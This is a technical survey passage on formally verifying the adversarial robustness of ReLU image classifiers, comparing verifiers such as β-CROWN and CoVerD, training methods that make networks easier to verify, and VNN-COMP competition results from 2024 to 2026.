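The table gives verified accuracy and average time per image. The three methods that use branch and bound (β-CROWN, BICCOS and the last version of affine-image propagation) had a time limit of 150 seconds. The ReLU counts follow from the layer shapes. The first six networks are the ones retrained for a small Lipschitz bound. CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv4 were trained adversarially, and CNN-small NOR was presumably trained in the ordinary way.

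| Network | ReLUs | Radius | β-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A | 6,244 | 24/255 | 20% / 97 s | 20% / 98 s | 49% / 5 s | 51.5% / 3 s | 54% / 9 s | 55.5% |
| CNN-B | 16,634 | 24/255 | 3% / 143 s | 3% / 143 s | 49.5% / 9 s | 52.5% / 7 s | 58% / 11 s | 59.5% |
| CNN-C | 2,568 | 24/255 | 35.5% / 38 s | 35.5% / 40 s | 42.5% / 5 s | 45% / 3 s | 45.5% / 7 s | 47% |
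| ConvSmall | 4,852 | 24/255 | 18% / 101 s | 18% / 102 s | 43.5% / 4 s | 47.5% / 4 s | 51% / 8 s | 52.5% |
| ConvDeep | 6,756 | 24/255 | 30.5% / 60 s | 31.5% / 59 s | 45.5% / 11 s | 47.5% / 6 s | 49.5% / 7 s | 50% |
| ConvLarge | 62,464 | 8/255 | 6% / 139 s | 6% / 140 s | 63.5% / 39 s | 66.5% / 8 s | 70.5% / 14 s | 72.5% |
| CNN-small NOR | 6,244 | 8/255 | 24% / 105 s | 25% / 104 s | 34.5% / 7 s | 51.5% / 21 s | 61.5% / 40 s | 75.5% |
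| CNN-A-Adv | 6,244 | 32/255 | 12.5% / 122 s | 13.5% / 123 s | 9% / 8 s | 39.5% / 25 s | 49% / 49 s | 63.5% |
| CNN-A-Adv4 | 6,244 | 32/255 | 12.5% / 118 s | 13.5% / 116 s | 14.5% / 7 s | 37.5% / 21 s | 42% / 43 s | 53% |

On CNN-B, β-CROWN left 56.5% of the images neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. Affine-image propagation with branch and bound left 1.5%, in less than a tenth of the time. A longer time limit would probably not have helped β-CROWN or BICCOS much. In the 2025 experiments, on a different graphics card, BICCOS averaged 302 seconds per image on CNN-B and also proved 3% of the images robust.

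A much cruder method also beat them on this network. It multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants and checks whether the margin could fall to zero within the radius, without examining any ReLUs. It took 0.3 seconds and proved 33% of the images robust, but it proved none robust on the three networks without Lipschitz training.

If the √n argument is right, bound propagation should do worse on wide layers, and the results for the five networks tested at 24/255 roughly fit this. Of the images that withstood attack, β-CROWN verified 76% on CNN-C and 61% on ConvDeep, whose widest layers have 1,800 and 2,048 ReLUs. It verified about 35% on ConvSmall and CNN-A, whose widest layers have 3,600 and 4,096, and 5% on CNN-B, whose widest has 8,192. Total ReLU count fits less well, since ConvDeep has more ReLUs than ConvSmall or CNN-A but β-CROWN verified a much larger share of its images. However, five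 networks with different weights are weak evidence.

Without branch and bound, the new method improved on SDP-CROWN by 2 to 4 percentage points on the retrained networks and by 17 to 30.5 points on the others. The experiments used the affine-image constraint only on those other networks, and only in the first layer. The smaller gains on the retrained networks presumably come from the free slopes, since the balls were already nearly tight.

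The remaining gaps also depend on training. With branch and bound, they are at most 2 points on the retrained networks, including ConvLarge, which has 62,464 ReLUs. They are 11 to 14.5 points on the other three networks, which have a tenth as many ReLUs. The networks with small gaps were less accurate on unaltered images. Among three networks with the same layout, CNN-A classified 62% correctly, CNN-A-Adv 70.5%, and CNN-small NOR 80.5%.

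### Changing a few pixels by any amount

An attacker might instead change only a few pixels, but give them any colour. Once the positions are fixed, three pixels have nine colour values, each free to range from 0 to 1. This is a box, so an ordinary verifier can handle it. But a proof of robustness must cover every choice of positions, and the number of ways to choose three pixels out of 1,024 is

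1,024 × 1,023 × 1,022 / 6 = 178,433,024.

At one millisecond per choice, checking them all would take about 50 hours for a single image. Allowing four pixels to change would raise the number of choices to about 46 billion.

A verifier can cover many choices of pixels with one proof. If no change to a block of 50 pixels alters the prediction, the network is also robust to changes in any three of them, so one proof covers 19,600 groups of three. The blocks have to overlap so that every group of three pixels in the image lies in at least one block. Mathematicians have studied such collections, called covering designs, for decades. For example, the seven blocks 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367 cover all 21 pairs that can be chosen from seven pixels. Larger blocks reduce the number of proofs but make each one harder.

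*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, which first tries a fast incomplete verifier on each block of pixels. If the proof fails, it covers the block with smaller ones. When a block has only as many pixels as the attacker may change, CoVerD calls a mixed-integer verifier. An earlier tool, Calzone, worked in the same way, but its coverings had many more blocks. CoVerD takes efficient designs from projective geometry, which exist only for certain numbers of points, and deletes the surplus points. It was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

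Both tools prove more than necessary, because they let every pixel in a block change at once. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) describes a tighter bound. If an attack can change three pixels, the verifier bounds a weighted sum of pixel values by counting only the three changes that can lower it most. This made verification 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on CoVerD's hardest benchmarks.

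*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) can also branch on individual pixels. For three changed pixels, it can create 1,024 subproblems, each of which fixes one changed pixel and leaves 522,753 possible pairs for the other two. If the bound for a subproblem is not positive, it fixes a second pixel and then a third. It can skip any pair that includes a pixel whose own subproblem it has already proved. It can also start from blocks, as CoVerD does, and it first bounds a sample of subproblems to estimate which plan will be fastest.

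With five changed pixels and a time limit of 1,800 seconds, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. CoVerD proved 375 with the tighter bound and 100 without it. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch is less likely to start by fixing individual pixels, and Deng and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to processing many subproblems at once.

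There is much less evidence on CIFAR-10. Deng and colleagues tested ten images with three changed pixels on one network with 4,852 ReLUs. The network classified nine correctly, and four of those had known adversarial examples. FocusBranch proved four of the remaining five robust, in an average of 302 seconds each. CoVerD with the tighter bound proved three robust within the same 1,800-second limit, but that result comes from earlier runs on another machine, and a difference of one image is weak evidence that FocusBranch is better.

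Even with only three changed pixels, the bounds on this network were so loose that FocusBranch relied heavily on the mixed-integer solver. On ConvSmall, which has the same number of ReLUs, β-CROWN took an average of only 6.8 seconds per image when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255.

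## Training networks that are easier to verify

A verifier can prove or disprove robustness for many more images on one network than on another with identical layers, mostly because of how the networks were trained. Some researchers therefore make networks easier to verify by adding terms to the adversarial training loss that make more ReLUs stable. Others use certified training, which minimises a bound on the worst-case loss. Both approaches have extended verification to larger networks or larger values of epsilon, but the resulting networks usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly.

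### Sparse weights

Xiao and colleagues began with adversarially trained networks, added one change at a time, and measured the effect with the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The table shows their results for the 4,804-ReLU MNIST architecture at epsilon 0.1. The first row covers 100 images with a one-hour limit, and the others cover the whole test set with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

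| Training | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + removal of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

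The L1 penalty adds a small multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss, which drives many weights close to zero. It had by far the largest effect, since smaller weights make the pre-activations vary less, so more ReLUs stay stable.

Setting every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged but halved the solving time. It also cut the time to compute bounds from 79 to 19 seconds. Fewer nonzero weights make each linear program smaller, so sparsity speeds up verification even when the verifier has the same number of ReLUs to split.

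The next step removes ReLUs that nearly always stay in one phase. If fewer than 10% of the training images activate a ReLU, its output is always set to zero. If fewer than 10% leave a ReLU inactive, it is changed to always pass its input through.

### A penalty on unstable ReLUs

The last row of the table adds a term to the loss that rewards stability directly. For a ReLU whose pre-activation has bounds l and u, the term is

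−tanh(1 + ul).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is close to −1. If the signs differ, the product is negative and the term is larger. A ReLU with bounds of 1 and 3 is stable and contributes −tanh(4), or about −0.999. One with bounds of −1 and 3 is unstable and contributes −tanh(−2), or about 0.964. Training minimises the sum of these terms over all ReLUs, multiplied by a weight that sets its importance relative to accuracy.

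Training with this function pushes an unstable ReLU's l upward in proportion to u, and its u downward in proportion to the size of l. For bounds of −1 and 3, the push on l is three times as strong as the push on u, so the ReLU tends to become always active. For bounds of −3 and 3, the term is −tanh(−8), where the curve is almost flat, so the penalty has practically no effect. The penalty therefore works best on ReLUs that are already fairly close to stable.

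Xiao and colleagues compute l and u during training with interval arithmetic, because linear programs would take too long. Their refined version cancels terms that pass through always-active ReLUs. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5 for the sum of ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(2 − x), while the refined version gives exactly 4. Both versions sometimes count a stable ReLU as unstable, so training penalises it unnecessarily, but they never overlook an unstable one.

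### The price at 8/255

For CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used the 6,244-ReLU network, again with a 120-second limit. All the networks in the next table were adversarially trained with sparse weights and ReLU removal. The upper bound comes from PGD or the verifier's counterexamples, whichever gives the lower value.

| Epsilon | Stability penalty | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Upper limit | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time |
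|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | none | 64.64% | 45.53% | 50.23% | 360 | 21.8 s |
| 2/255 | refined intervals | 61.12% | 45.93% | 47.79% | 234 | 13.5 s |
| 2/255 | plain intervals | 57.83% | 44.44% | 45.33% | 170 | 6.3 s |
| 8/255 | none | 50.69% | 7.09% | 31.28% | 666 | 82.9 s |
| 8/255 | refined intervals | 40.45% | 20.27% | 22.74% | 54 | 22.3 s |
| 8/255 | plain intervals | 46.19% | 18.90% | 26.07% | 278 | 33.6 s |

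At 8/255 the penalty nearly tripled verified accuracy and cut the number of unstable ReLUs by a factor of twelve, but test accuracy fell by about ten percentage points. The upper limit on robust accuracy also fell, from 31.28% to 22.74%, so the penalised network may be robust on fewer images than the original. Its verified accuracy is higher because the verifier can prove robustness for nearly all of those images. On the original network the verifier timed out on 26% of the test set, too many to tell which network is more robust.

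At 8/255, the penalty with plain intervals seems to offer the better tradeoff. Its verified accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with refined intervals, but its test accuracy was 5.7 points higher, despite five times as many unstable ReLUs. At 2/255, the penalty with refined intervals raised verified accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered test accuracy by 3.5 points. Verified accuracy had little room to improve because the verifier had already settled more than 95% of the test set without the penalty.

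The same training gave lower verified accuracy on the larger architecture of Wong and colleagues, which has 62,464 ReLUs, than on the small network. On the first 1,000 test images, verified accuracy was 41.40% at 2/255 and 19.80% at 8/255. Test accuracy was 61.41% and 42.81%, barely higher than the small network's.

At 2/255, the larger network had fewer unstable ReLUs than the small one (197 against 234) but took more than twice as long to solve. Computing its bounds took another 336 seconds per image, compared with 53 for the small network. Stability training can remove most of the case splits that extra ReLUs would cause, but the verifier still has to pass bounds through every layer.

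### Other ways to make ReLUs stable

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, in *Training for Verification* (2024), compared 18 combinations of training methods and ways of estimating stability. One of their new methods, bias shaping, shifts the constant term in a pre-activation. A ReLU with estimated bounds of −0.2 and 2.2, for example, needs a shift of only 0.2 to become always active. The other, stable pruning, removes ReLUs that are nearly stable and trains the network further to compensate. The best combinations let verifiers solve up to five times as many problems or run up to 14 times as fast, with no loss of accuracy. Those figures are maximums over several datasets and verifiers, so they give little indication of the gains on CIFAR-10.

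*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that computes no bounds during training. At each step, the method searches the perturbation set for an altered image whose pre-activations differ as much as possible from those of the original, then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The search works like an adversarial attack, except that it targets the hidden layers as well as the prediction.

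The CIFAR-10 networks were trained at a perturbation radius of 8/255, and α,β-CROWN was run on 200 test images with a limit of 180 seconds per image. The large network in the table has 62,464 ReLUs.

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Stable at 2/255 | Verified at 2/255 | Stable at 8/255 | Verified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Adversarial | 62.8% | 76.2% | 49.0% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
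| Small | Stability penalty | 56.0% | 80.4% | 48.5% | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Small | Consistency | 51.8% | 91.6% | 42.0% | 57.7% | 7.5% |
| Large | Adversarial | 75.5% | 42.3% | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Large | Stability penalty | 74.1% | 44.1% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Large | Consistency | 64.9% | 80.3% | 39.0% | 43.3% | 0.5% |

Consistency training always produced the most stable ReLUs, but on the small network it gave the lowest verified accuracy at 2/255. The network classified only 51.8% of the unaltered images correctly, and no verifier can prove an image robust if the network misclassifies it. On the large network at the same epsilon, consistency training more than quadrupled verified accuracy compared with adversarial training but lowered test accuracy by about 11 points.

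Liu and colleagues also compared methods at similar accuracy by fine-tuning ordinary networks until they had lost either 1 to 2 or 6 to 7 points of accuracy. Consistency training again verified the largest share of images at 2/255, so lower accuracy doesn't explain all of its advantage.

At 8/255, a stable share of 43% on the large network leaves about 35,000 unstable ReLUs, and α,β-CROWN verified one of 200 images. The networks on which complete verifiers have succeeded at this epsilon have a far larger share of stable ReLUs. More than 98% were stable in Tjeng and colleagues' residual network, and more than 99% in Xiao and colleagues' penalised network. With the same penalty, at most 10.8% of the ReLUs in Liu and colleagues' networks were stable, but those networks classified far more unaltered images correctly.

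### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

Another approach replaces some ReLUs with linear functions instead of training them to be stable. A verifier doesn't have to relax or split a linear function. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) start with an adversarially trained network and rank its ReLUs both by the number of images for which each is unstable and by how strongly the output depends on it. They replace ReLUs that are often unstable but have little effect on the output, giving each a linear function az + b, where z is the pre-activation. They then train a and b along with the network's weights.

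The following results are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255. α,β-CROWN was run with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The numbers of unstable ReLUs are calculated from the published percentages and the layer sizes. The average times exclude images that the network misclassified and images on which an attack had already succeeded.

| Network | ReLUs replaced | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Unstable ReLUs | Mean time |
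|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | none | 79.95% | 37.40% | 62.23% | 2,640 | 127.5 s |
| CNN-B | 30% | 77.10% | 49.00% | 60.87% | 1,190 | 64.8 s |
| CNN-B | 50% | 74.08% | 50.40% | 58.76% | 890 | 39.3 s |
| CNN-B | 80% | 61.20% | 44.40% | 48.34% | 310 | 15.3 s |
| ConvBig | none | 84.90% | 1.30% | 68.10% | 11,090 | 121.6 s |
| ConvBig | 30% | 71.97% | 27.30% | 54.97% | 6,430 | 159.7 s |
| ConvBig | 50% | 62.23% | 39.12% | 47.73% | 2,700 | 42.8 s |
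| ConvBig | 80% | 55.20% | 41.00% | 44.27% | 1,180 | 10.9 s |

On CNN-B, replacing 30% of the ReLUs raises verified accuracy by 11.6 points and lowers test accuracy by only 2.9. Beyond 50%, verified accuracy falls even though the verifier leaves fewer images undecided. With 80% replaced, the verifier proves robustness for over nine tenths of the images that survive attack, but far fewer images survive. Average verification times can mislead because, on the original ConvBig, the verifier stopped early on some images when the bounds were far too loose.

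The choice of ReLUs matters, since replacing a random half on ConvBig gave only 3.9% verified accuracy. On CNN-B, replacing the chosen half with zeros gave 48.4%, two points less than replacing it with lines. Chen and colleagues also combined the lines with a weight penalty, removal of small weights and the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues. This raised CNN-B's verified accuracy to 52.55% and its test accuracy to 76.15%, so the methods partly complement each other.

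The largest network tested, ConvHuge, has seven layers and 17.2 million parameters. Before grafting, α,β-CROWN could not fit its verification problem into 48 GB of GPU memory. After grafting replaced half the ReLUs, the verifier proved the network robust on 28.3% of the images, but test accuracy fell from 90.68% to 62.62%.

Replacing ReLUs helps much less at a larger epsilon. At 8/255, the verifier proved 0.3% of images robust on the adversarially trained CNN-B, 4.7% with half the ReLUs replaced and 14.9% with 80% replaced. Test accuracy fell from 66.47% to 58.87% and then to 46.76%.

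*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that such methods do not verify the original network. This objection is decisive for someone who must verify a network already in use, but it matters less to a developer who can deploy the modified network, because the proof then applies to the deployed network. The paper's own method leaves the network unchanged and looks for ReLUs that become stable within each subproblem of the search.

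### Training on interval bounds

The simplest and most influential form of certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which is the interval arithmetic described earlier in a form that suits a GPU. For each layer, it stores the centre μ and the radius r of every value's range. If a layer has weights W and constants b, the new values are

μ′ = Wμ + b,

r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer then replaces each lower and upper bound with zero if it is negative. For the three-input neuron from earlier, the centre is 0.05 and, at epsilon 8/255, the radius is about 0.110.

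At the last layer, interval bound propagation produces a lower bound on each margin. Training computes the loss as if every margin equaled its lower bound, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. If the bounds are positive after training, they prove robustness without any search. Each layer needs only two matrix multiplications, so computing the bounds takes about as long as running the network twice.

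Certified training can still take much longer overall because it needs many more passes through the data. Chen and colleagues report that earlier studies used 2,000 and 3,200 passes on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 to 200 for adversarial training. They also ran one certified method on CNN-B at 2/255, which took 16.3 hours and reached 58.00% test accuracy and about 47.6% verified accuracy. Adversarial training followed by grafting took 1.1 hours and did better on both measures.

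### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

Training on a tighter relaxation than interval bound propagation (IBP) often produces worse networks, even though interval bounds are the loosest in common use. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes IBP as the method of choice for training because it is easier to optimise, while tighter bounds suit complete verifiers better. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as central to all recent leading methods.

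Nikola Jovanović and others called this a paradox in 2022 and traced it to two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. The loss is continuous if a tiny change in the weights doesn't make it jump. Sensitivity describes how complicated the relationship between the weights and the bound is. Tighter relaxations often do worse on one or both.

CROWN's fixed rule for choosing slopes can make its bound jump. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(z), and z ranges from −1 to u. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 if u is less than 1 and slope 1 if u is greater. At u = 0.99, the bound on the margin is 0.5. At u = 1.01, the line falls to −1 at z = −1, and the bound drops to −0.5, although the network has hardly changed. Interval arithmetic gives 0.5 in both cases. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which doesn't account for such jumps.

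Another explanation is that training on interval bounds favours weights for which these usually loose bounds are nearly exact. In the earlier example of two identical neurons, interval arithmetic was imprecise because the next layer subtracted one from the other. If the next layer adds them instead, the interval is exact. Training on interval bounds therefore penalises computations that rely on cancellation.

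Yuhao Mao and others supported this account in 2023 by deriving conditions on the weights under which interval bounds are exact. They argued that these conditions restrict the network enough to explain some of the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that certified training also tends to restrict the network by leaving many ReLUs permanently inactive, which makes them easy to verify but means they contribute nothing to the prediction.

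The two explanations are compatible, because a smooth loss makes good weights easier to find, while the pressure towards exact intervals limits which weights count as good.

### Mixing interval bounds with attacks

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound. Networks trained only on attacks are hard to verify, while training only on the IBP bound restricts networks heavily. Since 2022, the leading methods have aimed for a loss between the two.

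SABR uses an attack to find an image with high loss in the perturbation set, then propagates intervals from a small box around it. If the box is a tenth as wide as the full set, the three-input neuron's radius at 8/255 shrinks from 0.110 to 0.011, so the intervals are much tighter in later layers too. TAPS propagates intervals through the first part of the network, then attacks the second part within the resulting box. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the loss under attack and the IBP loss.

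The training loss in these methods no longer has to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR's small box, for example, leaves out most of the permitted images. A low training loss therefore does not prove robustness, and a separate verifier has to establish it afterwards. The studies that introduced SABR and TAPS used MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. Training no longer has to make every interval tight, because the verifier can tighten some of the loose bounds by splitting the problem into subproblems.

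Most of these studies use the same seven-layer network. It has two convolutional layers with 64 filters at full resolution, three with 128 filters at half the width and height, a fully connected layer of 512 ReLUs and the output layer. That makes

2 × 65,536 + 3 × 32,768 + 512 = 229,888 ReLUs.

The design has about 17.2 million parameters, so ConvHuge is probably the same network or a close variant. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban called completeness unrealistic for a network with roughly 230,000 ReLUs, which probably also uses this design.

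Alessandro De Palma and others introduced MTL-IBP in 2023 and reported a test accuracy of about 80% and a verified accuracy of about 63% at 2/255. At 8/255, the figures were about 53% and 35%. SABR had reached nearly the same results a year earlier.

Progress since 2018 has been very uneven. At 2/255, Wong and colleagues reached a test accuracy of 68.28% and a verified accuracy of 53.89%, and both measures have since risen by about ten points. At 8/255, Xiao and colleagues' comparison lists an interval-based method by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev with a test accuracy of 54.20% and a verified accuracy of 35.20%. That result used only 500 images and an epsilon of 7.65/255, but it is close enough to suggest that five years of work on ReLU networks gained very little at the larger epsilon.

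Part of the reason may be that mixing leaves more work to the verifier. At 2/255, a modest number of splits can make up for looser bounds, so training can constrain the network less. At 8/255, the triangle relaxations are much looser and more ReLUs are unstable, so training has to keep the intervals tight.

SortNet, a type of network introduced in 2022 that sorts values instead of applying ReLUs, has done better at 8/255, with a test accuracy of about 55% and a verified accuracy of about 40%. Its design ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. A margin can therefore shrink by at most twice epsilon, so checking robustness takes a single run of the network. At 2/255, SortNet had lower test and verified accuracy than the mixed methods.

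### Larger networks or simpler functions

These results could mean that training has made very large networks verifiable, or that it has turned them into simpler functions that are easier to verify but less accurate. Xiao and colleagues lean towards the second reading for their own methods, which they say appear to compress networks into "more compact, simpler forms". They suggest that accuracy can survive because most networks have more parameters than they need.

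The evidence from stability penalties and grafting mostly fits the second reading. Larger networks showed no clear advantage after training, though they should have if these methods preserved what a large network can do. Xiao and colleagues' network with ten times as many ReLUs had almost the same test accuracy as the small one and lower verified accuracy. When grafting replaced half the ReLUs with linear functions, verified accuracy was 50.4% on CNN-B, 39.1% on ConvBig and 28.3% on ConvHuge. Both larger networks also had lower test accuracy than CNN-B after grafting, although both had higher test accuracy before it.

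Mixed certified training at 2/255 fits this pattern less well. A network with about 230,000 ReLUs reached about 80% test accuracy, as high as adversarially trained CNN-B, which has 16,634 ReLUs, and about 63% of the images were proved robust. On CNN-B, the best combination of grafting and penalties led to proofs for 52.55%. The training methods also differ, so size may not explain the whole gain, but the large network clearly outperforms a small one trained for stability. ConvHuge, which probably has the same design as the large network, was too large for the verifier's memory when trained only adversarially.

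Training the network to be certifiable still lowered its accuracy. ConvHuge classified 90.68% of unaltered images correctly after adversarial training at 2/255, about 11 points more than the certified network. Classifiers without any robustness training exceed 95% on CIFAR-10, although they usually have different architectures.

Part of that loss comes from adversarial training, which lowers accuracy more at a larger epsilon. Before any attempt to make CNN-B easier to verify, its test accuracy was 79.95% after adversarial training at 2/255 and 66.47% at 8/255. Replacing 80% of the ReLUs in the 8/255 network lowered accuracy by nearly 20 more points, and the verifier could still prove only 14.9% of the images robust.

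## What the tools solve within a fixed time limit

Most studies of verifiers use their own networks, time limits and hardware, which makes their results hard to compare. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run many verifiers on the same problems. Its results show which tools are strongest, but they are less reliable for judging the largest network a verifier can handle, because the share of problems solved depends heavily on how the proposers chose them.

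### Rules and rankings

An instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits can total at most six hours, for example six one-hour instances or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers run the tools on rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Each team chooses either a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU or one of the machines with fewer processors and a GPU.

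A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. Speed within the time limit earns no extra points. Teams may adapt their tools to the benchmarks, but they must fix the settings before the organisers publish the final test instances.

The first competition was less formal. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two tools, called it friendly because the organisers did not rank the entries and mainly wanted to share benchmarks. One of the group's tools, Venus, used mixed-integer programming and was among the best on several benchmarks.

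In the 2024 competition, tools running on machines without GPUs placed second, third and fourth, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). By July 2026, the top eight tools all ran on machines with GPUs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

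| Tool | Place in 2024 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Marabou | 3 | – | – |

In 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points on the main set of 16 benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues also computed the scores with a tiny tolerance for rounding in counterexamples. With that tolerance, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600, so no tool beat it on any of the 16.

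The 2026 competition in Lisbon had 24 main benchmarks and 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%). Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new entry, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines known techniques, including tuned slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU.

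### How the other tools work

Like Ehlers's Planet solver, NeuralSAT searches over phases as a SAT solver does and stores a rule against each combination it has ruled out. In the earlier example, where ReLUs D and E cannot both be active, the rule is "D is inactive or E is inactive". Whenever the search later makes D active, NeuralSAT can set E to inactive without computing another bound. BICCOS would turn the same fact into a cut. Unlike many of its rivals, NeuralSAT runs with the same settings on every benchmark.

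PyRAT computes bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. For the three-input neuron from the beginning, at epsilon 2/255, this gives

0.05 + 0.0078e₁ − 0.0157e₂ + 0.0039e₃.

Two copies of a neuron have the same expression, so subtracting one from the other gives zero, whereas interval arithmetic would give a range. Each unstable ReLU adds a variable that represents the error of its relaxation. PyRAT splits input ranges on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

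nnenum moves forward through the network with star sets. A star set consists of linear constraints on the input and a formula for each neuron's value. When a ReLU is unstable, nnenum can divide the set in two and continue with both parts. In the one-input example, it first divides the range of x at 0, where ReLU A changes phase, and then divides the positive part at 0.5 for ReLU B. The three resulting sets match the three combinations of phases that inputs can produce, and a linear program finds the smallest margin in each. To avoid dividing at every unstable ReLU, nnenum first tries coarser sets. In 2026, it solved 98.4% of the aircraft collision-avoidance instances, on networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. It solved only 12.2% of instances on a benchmark of image classifiers with 1,750 ReLUs.

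Marabou uses the same approach as its predecessor, Reluplex. It also tightens bounds before and during the search, and splits a problem into parts that several processors can solve at once.

### The CIFAR networks in the competition

CIFAR networks featured heavily in the early editions. In 2022, half of the 12 benchmarks tested the robustness of image classifiers, and these six benchmarks included 13 CIFAR networks. By 2025, no benchmark consisted only of convolutional ReLU networks for CIFAR-10. The dataset still appeared in a benchmark of small fully connected networks, a transformer benchmark, and the source problems for a benchmark called ReluSplitter. Larger residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, had become the hard image problems.

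In 2026, a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training again included convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. The next table shows the 2026 results on three image benchmarks. The median covers only tools that solved at least one instance.

| Benchmark | Networks | Time limit per instance | Solved by the best tool | Median tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | fully connected, 1,750 ReLUs | 30 s | 84.4% | about 81% |
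| CIFAR-100 | residual, 17 or 19 convolutional layers | 100 s | 80.0% | 59.5% |
| Challenging Certified Training | seven layers, standard and wide | 360 s on average | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The smallest networks have the highest share of solved instances, but most of those answers are counterexamples. The CORA benchmark contains 180 instances on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Some of the networks had ordinary training and others certified training. With a limit of only 30 seconds, α,β-CROWN found 127 counterexamples and 25 proofs, and left 28 instances undecided. So even on networks with only 1,750 ReLUs, it proved fewer than half of the 53 instances without a known counterexample.

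SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, helps separate easy instances from hard ones. It runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops there, without splitting any ReLUs. Even so, it solved 1,551 instances in 2026, or 46% of the main set. On the CORA benchmark it found 21 proofs, only four fewer than α,β-CROWN, so splitting added very little there within 30 seconds.

SuperSimple proved nothing on the other two benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN found 127 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 27 on Challenging Certified Training. Both tools found the same number of counterexamples, 33 on CIFAR-100 and 11 on Challenging Certified Training. On these image benchmarks, α,β-CROWN's more elaborate search therefore added proofs but hardly any counterexamples that a simple attack would miss.

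### How selection changes the share solved

The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every image that plain CROWN could verify, which explains why SuperSimple proved none. It keeps a small share of images with known adversarial examples (about 18%) to catch tools that give wrong answers. α,β-CROWN therefore solved 80% of a set of harder images, and it would probably solve a larger share of a random sample of test images.

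The benchmark also has features that favour α,β-CROWN. The tool's developers proposed the benchmark, and the networks had undergone certified training with CROWN's bounds. Vibecheck, a tool from another team, still solved 158 of the 200 instances, two fewer than α,β-CROWN.

In *Challenging Certified Training*, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss under attack with a loss computed from interval bounds. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column of the table gives timeouts as a share of correctly classified images, since misclassified images need no search.

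| Dataset and epsilon | Network | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out | Timed out, of correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 7.9% |
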